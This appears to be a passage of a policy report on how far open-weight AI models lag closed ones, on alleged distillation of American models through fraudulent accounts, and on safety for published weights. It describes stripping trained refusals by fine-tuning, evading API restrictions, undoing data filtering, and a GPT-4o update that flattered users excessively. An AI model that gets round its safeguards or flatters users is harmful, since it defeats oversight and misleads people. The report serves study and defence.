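The average gap was about 8 points, and it probably grew a few days later when Fable 5.2 came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was well ahead of other open-weight models. GLM-5.3 scored between 36 and 47 in these fields, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash between 37 and 49. Small open models trail by much more. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini an overall score of 20 in November, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2.

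### Public tests, private tests and long tasks

When a benchmark's questions are public, developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. They can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test goes up. If developers of open-weight models do these things more than developers of closed ones, public tests will understate the gap between the two.

The LessWrong analysis looked for this effect in 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, the researchers set target scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each target. From about 110 measurements, they estimated that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

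The true gap may be smaller. Several testers run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and the hosts' software may have bugs that lower the scores. Some private tests were also not entirely private. For example, OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score.

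US government tests had similar results, though. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate leading Chinese models, and in the spring of 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. On CAISI's own benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old.

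DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 most on tests that developers could not easily prepare for. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

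To combine the results, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as an examiner might compare students who answered different questions. On CAISI's points scale, the chance that a model succeeds is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

where A is the model's ability and D is the task's difficulty. A 400-point difference in ability changes the odds of success tenfold. Suppose the stronger model has a 50% chance at a task, which is odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points weaker has odds of 1 to 10, or a chance of about 9%. On an easier task where the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time, the weaker one still succeeds about 47% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so DeepSeek would have about a 7% chance at a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time.

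CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed like GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On PortBench, it scored 42% to Claude Opus 4.8's 61%, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The test set-up also affected results, as GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% higher when CAISI added an instruction from Z.ai about how to lay out the answers.

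The gap depends on the type of task as well as on whether the questions are secret. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking against GPT-5, which was three months older. Kimi scored 89.3% and GPT-5 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and Kimi did slightly better on one set of mathematics problems. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that require many steps with software tools, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 73.5%.

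The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar split in 2025 data. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models lag by four months on the Artificial Analysis index, but by up to eight months on tests by the nonprofit METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own. AISI suggests two explanations, which could both be true: developers trailing the leaders may tune their models more heavily to mainstream benchmarks, or open models may struggle more with long tasks.

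Open models don't always do worse on private tests. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes ten simulated break-ins based on flaws the testers had found themselves, including one at a major American bank. In these tests, GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose outputs Z.ai had allegedly used to train it. Ten scenarios are too few to outweigh the larger studies, but the result is a reason to doubt that every good score by an open model comes from training for the test.

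### The UK study of hacking skills

Governments have measured models' hacking ability more closely than any other. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest candidates among open models. AISI wanted to know how long defenders have to prepare before hacking skills that first appear in closed models reach models anyone can download.

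The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

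The second part, "The Last Ones", was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and has to find its own way through. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
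| Result on the network attack | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a 100-million-token run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per narrow task | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

A 100-million-token run with either Claude Opus model cost about $85. The per-task costs cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time.

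AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those it had tested internally from January to September 2025. The seven-month figure comes from GLM-5.2's result on the network attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months on that test, since it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best closed model even when it came out.

The token budget made little difference on the narrow tasks. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. The budget mattered much more on the network attack. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. A test that ended at step 11 would have shown no gap between them. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next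 step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

AISI has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the network result as weaker evidence. The networks also have no staff or security software trying to stop the attack, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The study covers only hacking, so it doesn't show how far behind open models are at anything else. The cost figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers and may have paid different amounts.

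AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Such effort can improve results a great deal. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best software for giving a model tools and organising its work raised success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024.

The comparison also stops in February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match those advances as quickly as earlier ones.

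### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot unveiled the model and before Moonshot was due to publish the weights.

One test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches, from triggering the flaw to running any code on the target machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. But K3 did not reach the final milestone in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it in 20 on average. K3's score reflects partial progress that would not have let an attacker take over a computer.

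On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, up from step 11 for GLM-5.2, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, and the two most reliable succeeded six and seven times out of ten. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network without human help if someone gave it access and told it to.

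The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as the filters that block hacking requests, so they measured the models' full ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get. They could run only a few tests on K3 because of how Moonshot was hosting it. Its position on CAISI's overall hacking scale is therefore based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error. The assessment doesn't give K3's lag in months, but its results are hard to reconcile with the five-week lag calculated from the Artificial Analysis index.

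In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to well-known benchmarks, leaving it weaker elsewhere. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the network results fit his suspicion. They also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot put less work into hacking than into office tasks and programming.

Z.ai did focus on hacking with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports the company's own results from August. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but came third behind them on ExploitBench. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch's own index of hacking ability. Epoch's estimate is probably the better guide, because Z.ai's results cover fewer tests and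 the company had an obvious interest in publishing its best ones.

### Whether the gap is closing

The case that open models are catching up rests mainly on results from 2026. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Kimi K3 came within 3 points of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, and in November Hugging Face put the general lag at 2–5 months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

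The LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has since grown on both public and private tests. Epoch AI's general estimate of the gap also rose, from three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. That rise is weak evidence of a trend, because the first figure is an average going back to January 2023 and the second covers only five months.

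The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. Closed labs sometimes make a large advance that open models take months to match, so the gap looks small just after a strong open release and large just after a closed one. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from before the advances of April 2026. Epoch's October estimate of the gap in hacking came after those advances and was longer, though the two used different tests. The real gap may be larger than any of these figures, because closed labs keep some of their best models private and Epoch can't include a model without enough public results.

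R1 seems to have brought open models unusually close to the frontier, and the lag has since risen and fallen without a clear trend, so extrapolating from a short run of results is risky. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) drew a straight line through the lags on one benchmark and found that they would reach zero on 3 December. Doubleword treated the date as a joke and went on to check 18 benchmarks. A month before that date, Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed Claude Opus 5.5 in all six of Artificial Analysis's fields.

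A model several months behind the best can still do serious work or serious harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox, but not yet sent to users, to work out how to attack the flaws they repaired. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim.

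## Training on a rival's outputs and the limits on access that followed

Chinese developers may have stayed within months of the frontier partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones. This is a form of distillation, which developers also use to make small models from their own large ones. Anthropic and the US government accuse Chinese companies of doing it on a huge scale through fake accounts. Several researchers accept that it happens but doubt that it explains much of China's progress. Closed labs have begun to hide more of their models' outputs and to check more carefully who is using them.

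### How distillation works

The developer chooses tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the responses. The developer then filters them, for example with a program that removes solutions with the wrong final answer or text that repeats itself. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the weaker model, the student, to predict the remaining responses token by token.

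"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In the 2015 method that gave it its name, the student model learns the probability that the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this because APIs don't reveal enough, so they train on the text alone.

What the student model learns depends on which of the teacher's outputs the developer collects. The finished solution to a hard mathematics problem shows the student what a good answer looks like but not how the teacher found it. The teacher's reasoning text also includes the false starts and checks. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that data without this text would be very hard to train on.

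A teacher model can also grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning. This is most useful for work such as essays, which a simple program can't grade.

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), using its own model as the teacher. It fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. About 600,000 of these involved reasoning and 200,000 covered other tasks, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the six models. The table compares three of them with R1, GPT-4o, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

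| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
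| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics, though it was much worse at science and programming. Distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for models of the same size, even though the reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps and used far more computing power. But none of the students matched R1 on these tests. DeepSeek concluded that further advances may need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

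### The accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around API restrictions to collect the reasoning text that OpenAI normally hides. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work and had found new ways to disguise its requests.

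DeepSeek's paper gives a different origin for R1's first reasoning examples. R1-Zero generated them, human annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, and DeepSeek's V3 model rewrote others using the annotators' versions as a guide. This doesn't rule out that V3 had already learned from American models' text in pretraining.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company said it had identified the labs from IP addresses, payment methods and technical data attached to requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

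Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the account records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that commentators were unsympathetic because Anthropic had itself agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

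In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised the totals again and added more companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
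|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

In the September report, Anthropic also made a new kind of allegation, that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges as training data. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and showed customers Claude's responses as if Kimi had written them. Some of the requests contained working passwords and confidential company documents. If this is true, customers who chose a Chinese service unknowingly sent their data to an American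 company. People running the same models on their own machines would not have been affected.

US officials made similar accusations. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to Nusca (2026). He gave no details of how the government knew, according to CyberScoop.

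On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed the models each had allegedly copied. The agencies wrote that the copying campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is not a claim that Beijing ordered them. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

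China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the charges in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July. It said the charges lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be the result of copying.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic says the rapid progress of the labs it accused depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the US agencies go further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy.

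Lambert disagreed in February, partly because of the amount of data involved. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to noticeably affect its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. That could meaningfully improve post-training, since Ai2 used about 20 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3. Even so, he didn't think distillation was "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese labs could do.

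The September figures weaken the argument that the volumes were too small to matter. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times the one Lambert had dismissed. If exchanges were as long as he assumed, Alibaba's 151 million would total between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Developers discard much of what they collect, so volume is a poor measure of how much they benefit, but these campaigns were too big to be minor experiments.

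The other objection is that copying can't replace reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a leading model's ability. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled text mainly gives a model a starting point. After that, according to the essay, the model has to improve by learning from its own attempts, and another model's text is of little use. The developer still needs good tasks, reliable graders and a lot of computing power.

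DeepSeek's experiments support this. R1-Zero had no worked examples to copy. The company also tried reinforcement learning on a small mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family. That model dated from August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so it could not have been trained on a reasoning model's outputs. DeepSeek's trained version scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version.

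The Zyphra researcher adds that American labs pay specialist firms billions of dollars for similar material, which experts in subjects such as mathematics and medicine produce by solving problems and writing down their reasoning. Chinese labs could hire experts too, but copying a model is much cheaper, so losing access would raise their costs and slow them down for a while. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large companies with their own data.

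There is now some direct evidence of a slowdown. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation. If that is right, Z.ai depended on American models more than the sceptics suggested. But the company still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, and says it performs as well as models several times larger.

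Distillation probably saves Chinese labs the most time where they are furthest behind. Lambert cites a hard physics test on which American models are well ahead. A few good solutions from one of those models could get a Chinese lab started, but the lab would still have to do most of the training itself. Nobody has published a measurement of how many months distillation saves.

The claim about Kimi K3 is less convincing. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot unveiled K3, and Lambert thinks training on its outputs probably had no influence on K3. The Moonshot requests that Anthropic describes in most detail went mainly to its older Opus models, from which Moonshot could have learned a good deal.

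The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than on general tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's responses would contain plenty of programming but few attacks. Anthropic's account of Z.ai fits this hypothesis. It says Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because of the filters and turned to another American lab's best model. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released afterwards, did well at hacking in Z.ai's own results.

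However, Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous hacking abilities even when the examples contain little about hacking. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing K3's training data.

### What closed labs changed and who bears the cost

Hiding the reasoning text is the most direct defence, because that text is very useful for training. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning but soon hid it, probably for fear of distillation, Lambert thinks. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from altering the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation.

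The limits also affect customers who aren't trying to copy a model. A programmer whose agent makes a mistake can't read its full reasoning to find out why. Some prominent early research on reasoning used Gemini's visible reasoning text, but later researchers could not do the same. A developer with a new account who wants to correct an earlier message partway through a task faces the same restriction as someone distilling the model.

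In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used those routes most often. By September, it could also require customers to verify their identity if it saw signs that they were reselling Claude or working from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. This excludes universities and ordinary businesses as well as rival labs. Some of those excluded buy access from resellers, which run large networks of fake accounts. Anthropic says these resellers often save their users' conversations without consent, and that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts to train its models. The ban therefore helps sustain a market that supplies companies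 training their own models on Claude's outputs.

The closed labs' contracts also forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. These terms are several years old, and Lambert recalls that American academics and developers of open models used to worry about them a lot. The worry faded in 2024, and he knows of no action against a small developer, but a company with lawyers and investors is still likely to comply.

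This gives American developers a reason to train on the outputs of Chinese models instead. Thinking Machines began fine-tuning Inkling with text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that Thinking Machines could do this legally with Kimi but not with GPT or Claude. Sequoia invests in start-ups that would gain from looser terms, but its example is a good one. If Moonshot broke the rules by copying Claude, Inkling may have learned from Claude indirectly.

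The most worrying proposal came in a September advisory from the US agencies, which suggested that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that any customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Anthropic dropped its hidden limits on Fable 5 in June after customers made much the same complaint. A visible block would also stop a distiller, and it would let an innocent customer appeal.

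### Legitimate distillation and misappropriation

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts distillation as a training method. Anthropic calls it legitimate, and Kratsios says that legitimate distillation, used to make smaller and more efficient models, plays "a vital role" in open innovation. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights ask policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. They agree that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a real concern, but want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of broad limits on distillation.

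The letter leaves unclear whether training a rival model on Claude's responses counts as misappropriation if the customer deceives no one. Using fake identities or stolen payment cards is illegitimate whatever the customer does with the answers. But a start-up could pay for Claude under its own name and break only its contract by using the responses to train a small rival. Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation requires a covert, industrial-scale campaign, so it would probably not cover such a start-up.

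By November 2026 the US government had relied more on accusations and threats than on new rules about distillation. Quartz (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July of sanctions against foreign models built by "stealing from our great companies". The September advisory gave companies technical advice but imposed no penalties. A day later, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese companies.

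## Safety practice when weights cannot be recalled

Closed labs can ban customers who copy their models, and they use the same controls against people who want help with hacking or biological weapons. A developer that publishes its weights permanently gives up most of those controls, so it has to do its safety work before release. Researchers have made progress on this since 2025, but nobody has built a safeguard that a skilled and determined user with the weights can't remove.

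### What a developer gives up at release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

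| Protection | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them on every request | Anyone running the model can switch them off |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer can examine requests | A host can examine its own customers' requests; nobody sees private use |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer can refuse or remove a customer | A host can ban its customers, who can then run the model themselves |
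| Patches | One change reaches every user | A new version reaches only the people who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | Use stops everywhere | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | Users can sometimes get around them with prompts | Users can also remove them |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Users can supply some of what is missing in a prompt | Users can also train the knowledge back in |

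Some of these protections survive partly because many people use open-weight models through a host. Z.ai, for example, can filter requests to its own service. Several developers also publish separate safety models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, that screen requests and answers. These help a business stop customers from misusing its chatbot, but they have no effect on someone who runs the main model without them.

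A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but users can remove them with further training. Casper and colleagues, who include academics and staff of Britain's AISI, write that people have already modified thousands of open-weight language models to remove refusals. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

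### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a private copy to be as dangerous as possible and tested that copy. Counting the dangerous requests that the released version refused, as developers have often done to judge an open model's risk, would have shown little about what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of OpenAI's tests.

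The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods on the larger gpt-oss model. First they trained it to stop refusing, and refusal rates fell to nearly zero while the model kept its general abilities. Then they trained it further in biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far below a worrying level.

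OpenAI classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below that level. They also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to estimate marginal risk, meaning how much risk the release would add beyond that of models already available.

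In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often by small margins. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the modified model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

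The extra training in hacking made little difference. The researchers used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but the model's improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, using tools clumsily, or abandoning promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention doing so on a live system.

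Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison may exaggerate how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain the rival open models, which would probably have done better with retraining. It may also underestimate what an attacker could get from gpt-oss, because the training sets were small, the software was simple, and the researchers didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Most of the tests used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Published weights remain available while attackers' methods improve, so a test before release can only cover the methods its designers know about.

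The researchers acknowledge another weakness of marginal risk, which is that small increases add up. If ten open models came out in turn, each 3 points better on a dangerous skill than the best one before it, open models would end up 30 points more capable, even though every developer could fairly say that its release added little. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit on absolute risk. Less than a year after gpt-oss came out, Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack, though in a different test from OpenAI's.

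### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to remove dangerous material from the data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI trained several models of the same design from scratch, some of them on filtered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

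The filter's first stage searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. It kept documents with fewer than two such terms, more than 91% of the pretraining collection, without further review. In the second stage, a small language model classified the rest as safe to keep or not, so that harmless biology articles wouldn't be removed just for their vocabulary. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even the two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

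The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four answers gave 46% accuracy without any knowledge of biology, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and in a second version they had the model judge each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance level on the second version, with no measurable loss of general knowledge.

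The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models on biology papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models with the best protections added after pretraining withstood. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text, as ordinary users might. The protections added after pretraining quickly failed, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge.

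Ten thousand steps is still not much of an obstacle. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting the text is the harder part. The training data and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering protects best against knowledge that is scarce and takes an expert to collect, and would do much less about anything in a public database.

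Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, leaving out proteins from viruses. This filtering made the models worse at predicting features of viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, but left them about as good with other proteins. Training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for no more than about $80, even in the largest model. Recovery took three to six times as much computation at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, which gives some reason to hope that filtering is harder to undo in bigger models.

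Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a relevant passage, they answered questions about it well. A second protection, which disrupts the model's handling of dangerous subjects, helped, but no combination of protections in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can already find the right document may gain little from having a model read it.

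Filtering also doesn't work equally well for every kind of harm. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for attitudes or habits that a model can pick up anywhere. Hacking is also a hard case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

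Mildly filtering training data may achieve almost nothing. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable closed model trained without that reduction.

There is also a dispute about why the *Deep Ignorance* models were slow to relearn. If training uses only safe documents, the finished weights contain no information about the particular documents left out. In the notation of information theory,

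I(D_H; Θ) = 0

where D_H is the excluded sample, Θ is the trained weights, and I measures how much one reveals about the other. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) accepts this but argues that it doesn't determine how fast the model could learn the material later. The researchers rewrote part of an unfiltered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, so that it gave exactly the same answers as before. It then responded to the attack more slowly than the filtered model, although it had seen all the dangerous documents. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that a model is ignorant, and part of the original result may reflect how the numbers happened to be arranged.

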